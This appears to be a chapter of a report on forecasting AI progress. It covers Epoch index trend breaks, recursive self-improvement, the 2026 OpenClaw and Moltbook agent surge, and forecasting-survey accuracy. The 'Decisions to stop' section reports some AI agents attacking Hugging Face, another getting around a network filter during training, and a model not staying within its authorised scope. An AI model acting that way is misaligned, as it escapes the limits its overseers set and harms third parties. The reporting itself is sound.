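Understanding the new method didn't make people better at predicting what came next. According to 80,000 Hours, many analysts expected a slowdown during 2025 because more than two-thirds of the method's gain seemed to come from longer thinking time. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world didn't have enough chips for 10 or 100 minutes in ordinary use. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning of this kind might use compute a million times less efficiently than next-word training had. Over the year, forecasters on Metaculus pushed back their date for strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, from July 2031 to November 2033.

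The reasoning was sensible, but the expected slowdown didn't happen. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Wiblin, who had presented the case for a slowdown, later called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

### How long a change of slope stays hidden

Epoch AI looked for the date when the index began to rise faster. It took the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

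Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI penalised the extra parameters. Its stricter test favoured two lines by a factor of 5.7, which is decent evidence but well short of proof. When Epoch AI redrew the sample 2,000 times, the same test favoured two lines in about 80% of cases. The 90% interval for the size of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the 90% interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024.

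That second interval ends before o1-preview came out, although Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models. In METR's time horizon data, the break falls in October 2024, with a smaller speed-up of 40%. Even in hindsight, it isn't clear when the change began or whether reasoning models started it. The acceleration itself looks more certain. In a separate study, Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures.

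Epoch AI concedes that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break allows. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If the size of a unit also varies along the index, a bend in the trend line may partly reflect the scale rather than a change in the pace of progress.

For forecasting, the delay in detecting the break matters more than any of this. The evidence ran to December 2025, twenty months after the estimated break. Much of that delay was unavoidable. The old and new lines diverge by seven points a year, so they were only 3.6 points apart after six months, while the 90% interval for a single model at the time was three to five points wide. Until then, nobody could have told a new slope from one unusually good model. METR suspected in March 2025 that progress had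 sped up, and was probably right. A forecaster who kept to the old slope while waiting for firm evidence would have been about 12 points too low by the end of 2025.

Forecasters can allow for a break in the trend without foreseeing when it will come. One clear break in four years suggests roughly a one in four chance of another in any given year. That estimate rests on a single break, but it is better than extending a straight line and assuming no chance of one.

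### AI that speeds up AI research

A new training method gives a push and then wears off. If better AI makes AI research faster, and faster research makes better AI, the push could renew itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. With compute held fixed, the condition comes down to a product of three numbers:

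*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. *u* is the proportion by which one more point on the Epoch index raises research productivity, and *k* is the number of index points that models gain when training becomes 2.7 times as efficient, about 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if *u* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own uplift that *u* has been around 9% since coding agents arrived.

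That is below the threshold, but the loop already amplifies efficiency gains. If researchers find a trick that makes training 1% more efficient, then at 9% the resulting better models eventually bring another 0.59%, that gain brings a further 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The total would be 4.5% at 12% and 11% at 14%, and above the threshold it would have no limit. A small error in *u* therefore changes the total much more when *u* is close to the threshold than when it is far below.

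The errors are unlikely to be small. The 9% rests on engineers' self-reports, and the value of *r* is just as uncertain. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort grew ninefold a year and efficiency still only tripled, *r* would be a half and the threshold about 31%. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

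They also describe what could end one. Research may run short of data, chips for experiments, or human judgment about what to try. Some gains have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can only become twice as efficient. AI may also be much better at improving some parts of training than others, which would make progress speed up and then stall. The slope of the index would not reliably show which of these is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be fast without crossing it.

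The companies' own figures mostly measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that each engineer now ships about eight times as much code as before. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that this figure implies researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive. If other work had taken half their time and were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most have doubled their code output. Others at METR disagree with him, and Wiblin thinks extra code soon brings little extra research. He also notes that Anthropic's model proposed a better research direction than its staff in 64% of selected cases where the staff had gone wrong, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well.

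Willison (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The increase shows how much researchers want the agents, but it is very weak evidence of how much faster their research goes.

METR's investigation of Anthropic measured the outcome instead. The reported doubling was 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's internal index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In quick polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster, which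 METR treated as very weak evidence.

Hardly anyone had predicted an acceleration of that size. In July, Wiblin looked at the same company's index and saw a jump at Mythos Preview followed by two months at the old pace. He thought an unusually large model was the best explanation, but warned that two data points could not settle it. Four months and three unreleased models later, METR concluded that the pace had about doubled. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR (2026) had pointed to this mechanism in May, when it criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

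The finding may still be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the years from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves outside forecasters without the numbers they most need. At the beginning of September, the best score among public models was still rising at its usual 14 points a year.

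### Decisions to stop

No index includes a company's decision to hold back training or a release. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent got around a network filter during training, and OpenAI paused other training and tool-using work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

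On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. There was little sign of a slowdown afterwards. Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in August or September and another in September or October, and METR found the doubled pace in October. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the company was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved model, by late November, so it was at most a couple of months behind.

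Short pauses barely affect a trend. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would set the trend back about half a point, which is less than the uncertainty about any one model. A six-month halt would set it back seven points. But many forecasts concern the best model the public can use on a certain date, and a company can make such a forecast wrong by postponing one release from December to January.

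The timing of a pause depends on accidents, politics and what competitors do, so a forecaster can only give it a probability. A pause probably becomes more likely as capability rises, because companies tie some of their safety rules to capability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to Mowshowitz. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis and new safety steps within weeks. The index can't show how much those steps will slow the company down.

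### One year ahead and three years ahead

Popper's argument only slightly weakens a forecast for next year, because much of what will matter by then already exists, as o1 did before o3 and as Anthropic's unreleased models did before METR's report. The argument is a more serious objection to forecasts over periods long enough for today's methods to stop producing progress. Abilities that appear suddenly can make a forecast about a single test wrong over any period, but they matter much less for a broad index.

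New training methods and changes of slope limit the accuracy of forecasts one year out. In 2024 they made a difference of about five points in seven months, and nobody could have confirmed the change in time to correct the forecast. Pauses also limit the accuracy of one-year forecasts, but mostly for questions that depend on a release date. They would affect other questions more if a government or several companies stopped for much longer than anyone did in 2026.

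The research feedback loop affects forecasts at both ranges, and its effect grows with time. If the best public models sped up as much as Anthropic's index has, they would gain about 27 points a year instead of 14. After one year they would be about 13 points above the trend. By the earlier rule of thumb, the tasks they complete with 80% success would then be about six times as long as the trend implies. After three years the tasks would be nearly 200 times as long, even if the yearly gain stayed at 27 points.

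## Could the rapid uptake of personal AI agents in early 2026 have been foreseen?

The use of AI can change much faster than its capability. In January 2026 the Epoch Capabilities Index was still on the straight line it had followed since late 2024. Yet within about a week, a free program now called OpenClaw, which one developer had started as a weekend project, became the most talked-about AI tool on the internet. OpenClaw is a personal agent framework, software that connects a language model to one person's messages, files and accounts so that it can act for them continuously. People had predicted assistants like this for years, but they had been much vaguer about who would build them and how fast they would spread.

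### What OpenClaw is and how quickly it grew

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server. The user writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it passes the message to a language model the user has chosen. The model can read files, run commands, browse the web or send an email. *Agents Unleashed* describes OpenClaw's memory as a handful of text files that the user and the agent can edit. One holds facts about the user and another holds rules for the agent's behaviour. A "heartbeat" file sets when the agent starts up and checks for tasks, so it can sort the morning's email before the user gets up.

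Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, made the first commit (a saved change to the code) to what became OpenClaw on 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). He first called the project WhatsApp Relay and later Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's lawyers objected, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation.

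On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star, much like a public bookmark. The first star count below is Steinberger's own, quoted in Padmanabhan's *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time* (2026). The February count is Willison's, the April count is from finisky's *How OpenClaw Hit 350K Stars in 4 Months*, and the August count is from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

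| Date in 2026 | Stars | New stars per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | just over 100,000 | |
| 15 February | 196,000 | about 6,000 |
| 2 March | 247,000 | about 3,400 |
| early April | 350,000 | about 2,800 |
| 26 August | 388,000 | about 270 |

Open WebUI, another popular open-source AI project, took two and a half years to reach 130,000 stars. But OpenClaw's growth was already slowing by late February. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) gives an average of 5,900 new stars a day for February and March. That can't be right, because the total would have been well over 400,000 by April. The figure fits only the first half of February.

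### Stars measure attention, not use

Starring a project on GitHub takes one click and doesn't require installing anything. *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois* reports programmers' suspicions about the total, because people can buy stars and swarms of agents can give them. Some users claimed that OpenClaw starred its own page during installation, but others dispute this.

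A better reason for caution is that a forecast of agent use based on GitHub stars would have been badly wrong in 2023. In April of that year AutoGPT, a program that let a language model pursue goals on its own, gained stars about as quickly as OpenClaw later did. But according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, AutoGPT's agents got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, and most people soon stopped using it.

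Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they include updates as well as new installations. Huxiu reports that weekly downloads from npm, a registry that distributes the software, peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March. OpenClaw was then releasing a new stable version about every two days, so a computer that fetched every update would have been counted about three times a week. If every computer did so, 1.5 million downloads could mean roughly half a million computers. O'Reilly reports that security researchers found 135,000 copies exposed on the open internet, which suggests that at least that many were running. Hundreds of thousands of users seems more plausible than the millions of installations within a few days that *Agents Unleashed* mentions, because the project had only about two million visitors in that first week and installing it meant working at a command line. That is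 a lot for a hobby project less than four months old, but very few compared with the billions of people who use chatbots.

By the end of August, OpenClaw's weekly downloads were back to their level before the surge, and visits to its GitHub page had fallen from a peak of about 28.8 million to under 10 million. The fall in downloads probably exaggerates the loss of users, because OpenClaw had not released a stable version for almost seven weeks. But new GitHub stars had also dropped to about 800 a week, while Hermes Agent, a rival, was gaining almost 9,000. Anthropic had also stopped people from running OpenClaw on ordinary Claude subscriptions, which roughly doubled the cost for users who switched to paying by usage. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reported that the United States now had more copies running than China, where people had queued in Shenzhen in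 March to have it installed.

OpenClaw's decline doesn't mean that people gave up on personal agents. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* lists rivals from Nvidia, Google, Perplexity and others, including Meta's Muse, launched in September, and OpenAI's "dots", which run continuously on OpenAI's servers. Its writer moved from OpenClaw to Hermes and has had an agent of his own ever since, so he would count as a lost user in OpenClaw's figures but not in a count of everyone using personal agents.

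### Moltbook and its human authors

Much of the attention came from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January. Agents there discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion about crustaceans. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

The security company Wiz found that the forum's database was open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The forum didn't limit how many agents one person could register or check whether an "agent" was an AI.

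In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. An agent running on its heartbeat schedule posts at regular intervals, but its posts become irregular if its owner keeps intervening. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Accounts scoring below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the forum's most famous episodes to the first accounts that posted about them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

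The percentages are rough, because an agent also posts irregularly if it runs on a laptop that its owner closes at night, and Li's separate check of the posts' content found no relation to their timing. Li's best test was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were operating them by hand. But owners also had to log the regular agents back in, so the test may partly reflect which owners were paying attention.

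Even an agent that acts on a perfectly regular schedule follows a person's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Moltbook users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) said they chose the material, the direction and the limits rather than individual posts. One user's agent said, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine".

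Moltbook was new in its size. Jack Clark compared it to a Wright brothers demonstration in *Into the mist* because earlier experiments had connected tens or hundreds of agents, while Moltbook connected tens of thousands. His comparison still holds even though people turned out to be steering the agents. The stronger claim that agents had spontaneously formed a society has very little support.

### Why early 2026?

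None of OpenClaw's parts was new. As O'Reilly notes, developers had been building memory for agents for years, programs that run on a schedule are decades old, and the messaging apps already had well-documented ways to connect. The change since AutoGPT was that the models had become more reliable.

Small improvements in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks, because of the all-or-nothing effect from the previous section. For a task of 50 essential steps with independent mistakes, the chances of success are:

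| Success on each step | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 90% |

A small increase in the success rate per step, from 98% to 99.8%, turns an assistant that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The model can achieve this without making fewer mistakes. If it makes mistakes on 2% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it also finishes 90% of the tasks. Real mistakes aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a request will get many steps wrong, so the table only illustrates the effect.

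METR's time horizons give a rough idea of when agents became reliable enough for short errands. The success curve from the section on trend lines, with steepness *b* set to 1, implies that GPT-4 would complete about 26% of ten-minute tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86% and Claude Opus 4.5 97%. Someone who gave an assistant ten errands of that length a day would have had about seven failures a day with GPT-4, one or two with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one every three days or so with Opus 4.5. GPT-4 came out a month before AutoGPT's surge, and Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, the day before Steinberger's first commit. These figures come from software tasks, and errands such as booking a hotel may be harder for an agent.

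OpenClaw's design probably contributed to its rapid uptake. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, worked largely by clicking through websites, and once spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Most of OpenClaw's skills use command-line programs that connect directly to online services, so the agent can often avoid menus. OpenClaw also carried risks that a large company would probably have refused to take. It could have access to almost everything on the user's computer, and its default settings left it open to the internet without a password.

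Reliability still doesn't explain why the surge came in January. By the same calculation, GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have completed about 96% of ten-minute tasks, so someone could have built a fairly dependable personal agent that autumn. O'Reilly credits Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.6 came out in February, when OpenClaw was already famous. Better models made a surge possible from about the second half of 2025, but the month it came depended on when somebody put the parts together and how the news spread.

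### How imitation speeds adoption

People often take up a new tool because they see someone else using it. Suppose that a program has 1,000 users and each of them persuades, on average, a certain number of other people to join every week:

| New users per existing user per week | Users after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 26,000 |
| 1.0 | 256,000 |

A program that is five times as persuasive ends up with about 60 times as many users. Growth slows when most of the interested people have already joined, and it can reverse when users leave faster than they recruit others. (Marketing researchers use a fuller version of this idea, called the Bass model, which also counts people who adopt without seeing anyone else do so.)

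People are persuaded faster when they can see a product work. OpenClaw was easy to show off because its work appeared as a chat that anyone could understand from a screenshot. IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents* describes how recordings of agents completing tasks spread across X, TikTok and Reddit. One user said that his agent had got itself a phone number and called him in the morning. Moltbook was also a demonstration, though a misleading one. Hobbyists bought so many Mac mini computers to run their agents that the machines sold out, and this may have served as a demonstration too.

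Accounts differ on what started the rapid uptake. *Agents Unleashed* points to a post in late January on Hacker News, a technology forum. finisky thinks users' first five minutes with the agent mattered more than any post. Both could be right, since a popular post brings people in and a good first experience gives them something to tell others about. AutoGPT had popular posts but rarely gave people a good first experience. Reliability therefore affects adoption twice, because a demonstration persuades people to try an agent only if they think it will work for them, and they keep using it only if it does.

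The same process was visible in the autumn with Meta's Muse. Konik writes in *Muse Was My Gateway Drug to Grok Bot* that she had tried OpenClaw and disliked how easily it could make expensive mistakes. She thought little more about such agents for months, until people on her Twitter feed kept writing that their wives loved Muse. She used it to order library books and compare dishwashers, then published her invitation code, which gave free use to both her and anyone who signed up with it. This is only one anecdote, but it shows recommendations persuading someone whom an earlier agent had put off.

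Uptake is hard to forecast because nobody can know before a product exists how quickly people will be persuaded to use it. Even a small error in that rate makes the forecast less accurate every week. This is less of a problem when forecasting model capability, because a single viral post can't make a model better.

### What people had predicted

In Charles Stross's 2001 short story "Lobsters", the hero relies on software agents and receives a call for help from lobsters whose minds someone has copied into a computer. The resemblance amused many people after Moltbook's crustacean religion appeared. But OpenClaw's lobster comes from a pun on "Claude" and "claw", and Stross was writing fiction, without giving a date or probability. Science fiction includes thousands of stories about AI, so somebody can find one that fits almost any event after it happens.

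Daniel Kokotajlo came much closer to a real forecast. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like", which tells the story of AI year by year. For 2025 it has agents that can use a computer, browse the internet and run for long periods. For 2026 it has the line "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him. Kokotajlo was pleased with that prediction, but said he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years. He had also imagined assistants that played video games with their users, and had expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, neither of which happened. (The rest of his record comes later.)

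*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. It also predicted that the products would "struggle to get widespread usage". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged this correct and compared it to the launch of ChatGPT Agent. The group was grading its own prediction, made only a few months ahead, but critics of the industry described the same disappointment.

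The companies had been more hopeful. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, promised that ChatGPT would do things in the real world, such as fill in forms and book hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The news site Axios declared 2025 the year of AI agents.

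A year later, Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* concluded that none of this had happened. Newport acknowledged that coding agents had become impressive, but said that nothing comparable had appeared for other work and that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. He ended by asking readers to stop reacting to predictions. OpenClaw took off within weeks, and one reader returned to write that he had agreed with Newport until then and was now frightened.

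Newport was right about 2025, and even OpenClaw isn't a digital employee. But he was wrong to treat a missed date as evidence that such agents were far away. The executives predicted personal agents about a year too early, an error that matters more when planning next year's budget than when forecasting a decade. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which makes the claim that nobody knows how to build agents for demanding work look much weaker.

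In 2024 Apple also announced a new Siri, with a promised release date, that would understand what was happening across a person's apps and carry out tasks. Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that it reached a test version only in July 2026, after several delays and a $250 million settlement over Apple's advertising. She also lists Operator, OpenAI's first web-browsing agent, which the company shut down and folded into ChatGPT.

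### Four claims and four grades

The arrival of personal agents was well foreseen. Kokotajlo described them in 2021, five years ahead, and by 2025 several of the world's largest companies were trying to sell them. A prediction made in 2021 deserves a lot of credit, but one made in 2025 deserves very little because the only doubt by then was whether the products would work.

The timing was foreseen moderately well. Kokotajlo named the right year, though a random pick from the following ten years would have had a 10% chance of being right and a 30% chance of being within a year. "The age of the AI assistant" also has no defined threshold. 2026 fits if the phrase means that enthusiasts and large companies took up personal agents in earnest, but even in late November there is little evidence that most people have one. The executives wrongly predicted 2025, and nobody quoted here named a month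 or quarter.

OpenClaw's form came as a surprise, because it was open-source and came from outside the large companies. Altman, Weil and Apple had all described products that one company would build and control, and the assistants in *AI 2027* are commercial products too. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said that OpenClaw challenged the belief that a single provider has to control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. AutoGPT had also been open-source and from outside the large companies, but its failure made it easy to dismiss as a clue. By autumn 2026 the large companies were selling hosted agents, so the forecasts may still describe the longer run better than OpenClaw does.

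Nobody on this list foresaw the speed. Ordinary open-source projects were a poor guide, since even very successful ones had needed years to collect as many GitHub stars. AutoGPT was a better guide to how much attention an agent could attract, but a forecaster relying on it would have expected users to leave within weeks. Forecasters had also underestimated demand for AI in their revenue forecasts for 2025, but an error in total sales does little to help predict how one free program will fare.

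### What a forecaster could have asked in mid-2025

Some parts of the event would have made good forecasting questions before anybody had heard of OpenClaw. These are examples, with outcomes as of late November 2026:

| Question | Outcome | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Will an open-source AI agent first published after 1 July 2025 have 100,000 GitHub stars by 31 March 2026? | Yes, by 30 January | Stars measure attention |
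| Will any one personal agent have ten million weekly users by the end of 2026? | Open | Depends on what companies publish |
| Will the most-used personal agent run on users' own machines and take orders through messaging apps? | Disputable | No agreed count of users |
| Will a forum for AI agents report one million registered agents by March 2026? | Yes | About 17,000 people owned them |

The question about stars is the most clear-cut, and a sensible forecaster could have estimated the answer. If AutoGPT was the only comparable surge in the 31 months between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025, the chance of another in a given nine months was about 25%. That forecast would have been reasonable, even though its Brier score of 0.56 would have been much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

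The question about form has a different problem, which is that it is easy to write now because we know the answer. In mid-2025 a forecaster would have had to think of messaging apps among many possibilities, such as phone operating systems, browsers, email programs and smart glasses. Even someone who listed them all might have given each a modest probability, and we would now remember only the one that came true.

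Hindsight also makes the reliability argument, that a surge had to follow once agents could finish most short tasks, seem stronger than it was. By Newport's account, the industry's optimism about 2025 rested on a similar argument, that agents' skill in programming would carry over to other work, and that year's personal assistants disappointed people. The reliability argument was a fair reason to expect a surge within two or three years, with perhaps a third of the probability on 2026, but it gave no basis for predicting the month or the product.

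## How accurate are surveys and tournaments with many forecasters?

Surveys and tournaments reduce the problem of hindsight because the organisers write the questions in advance and keep every answer, including the wrong ones. They also make it possible to compare individuals with other forecasters. A researcher who badly underestimated AI revenue in 2025 looks less careless if hundreds of others who answered the same question in the same weeks underestimated it just as badly.

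### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey is the most useful of these records, because all its questions were about a single year that is now over. Its 421 respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it on Twitter, on a mailing list and through their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four out of five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A few had strong forecasting records, including Peter Wildeford, who came 14th, and Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

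The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result. Only 111 to 149 people gave a usable interval, depending on the question.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
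| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

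The OSWorld intervals probably refer to the first recorded result, 66.3%. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems. The AI's starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1.

The median forecast predicted nearly all of the rise on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, about three-quarters of it on OSWorld and a little over half on Cybench. It was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents expected companies to train hard for such a popular test and scores to climb quickly to the ceiling. That was reasonable, but the forecast of 88% was high for one model, since all the models Epoch AI has run on the test have together solved only 87% of the problems.

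The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project. o3 passed the median of the earlier answers before 2025 began, while the median of the later answers was about 10% too high. The combined median was within a point of the result, but it would have been far too low if the survey had closed a month earlier.

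The RE-Bench result is also inexact, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents also hadn't thought carefully about the scale, since they forecast a score above 1.82, which is roughly the highest that the survey's background notes allowed.

### Why the group missed on Cybench and revenue

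Both of the survey's large underestimates started from outdated figures. For Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, the survey form gave the best score so far as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent predicted a rise of 27 points from the figure on the form. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, and the error would have been 10 points instead of 20.

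The respondents' written explanations account for some of the rest. Some people described the tasks as hard without extending the trend. The fastest professional teams did need almost 25 hours for one of the tasks, but difficulty for people is a poor guide to what a model will manage a year later. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them.

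The median revenue forecast was 3.4 times the form's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. Applying the same factor to the correct baseline of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have reduced the error from $14 billion to less than $9 billion. This adjustment is generous to the respondents, because the form gave August as the date of OpenAI's figure, and a careful reader could have allowed for four more months of growth.

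The form also quoted OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Because sales were growing through the year, that implied an annualized figure of more than $11.6 billion by December. The median forecast of $16 billion therefore left less than $4.4 billion for Anthropic, xAI and any growth at OpenAI beyond its projection. So the group's forecast was not far from OpenAI's plan plus a modest sum for the other two companies.

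Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, which would have made their answers too low. Of 33 written explanations, two were clearly about the full year, nine were clearly about annualized revenue, and the other 22 were vague. This limited evidence suggests that most of the error came from the old figure and from growth that hardly anyone expected.

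The error on public concern went the other way. The median respondent expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem to reach 2% within months, the same share that named crime or race relations in April 2025. Some expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about AI safety would reach ordinary voters.

### Three questions about risk

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings that it gives its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act without human control, for example by evading attempts to shut it down) and 30% for helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The survey's organisers ruled that all three had happened, so the Brier score is

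(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.258

This is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% every time would score, but three questions are too few to prove much. Even if the group's probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three events would happen 12% of the time, and the group would score worse than the constant 50% forecast about 40% of the time.

The score also depends heavily on how the weapons question was resolved. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its list of risk categories with one that treats these weapons differently, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. They would then have scored the group on two questions, giving it a respectable 0.14. The organisers later counted the answer as yes, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 met the old threshold.

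That ruling seems fair, and we can learn from the miss even if the score isn't informative. A model could meet the old threshold either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the models would not produce truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked how much a model could help a beginner with known threats.

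### Groups did much worse in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH contains mathematics contest problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams ranging from school to professional level.

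For June 2022 the group forecast 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the group's 90% intervals. The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high. But the group had also forecast 52% on MATH for June 2025, so models nearly reached in one year a score the group had expected to take four.

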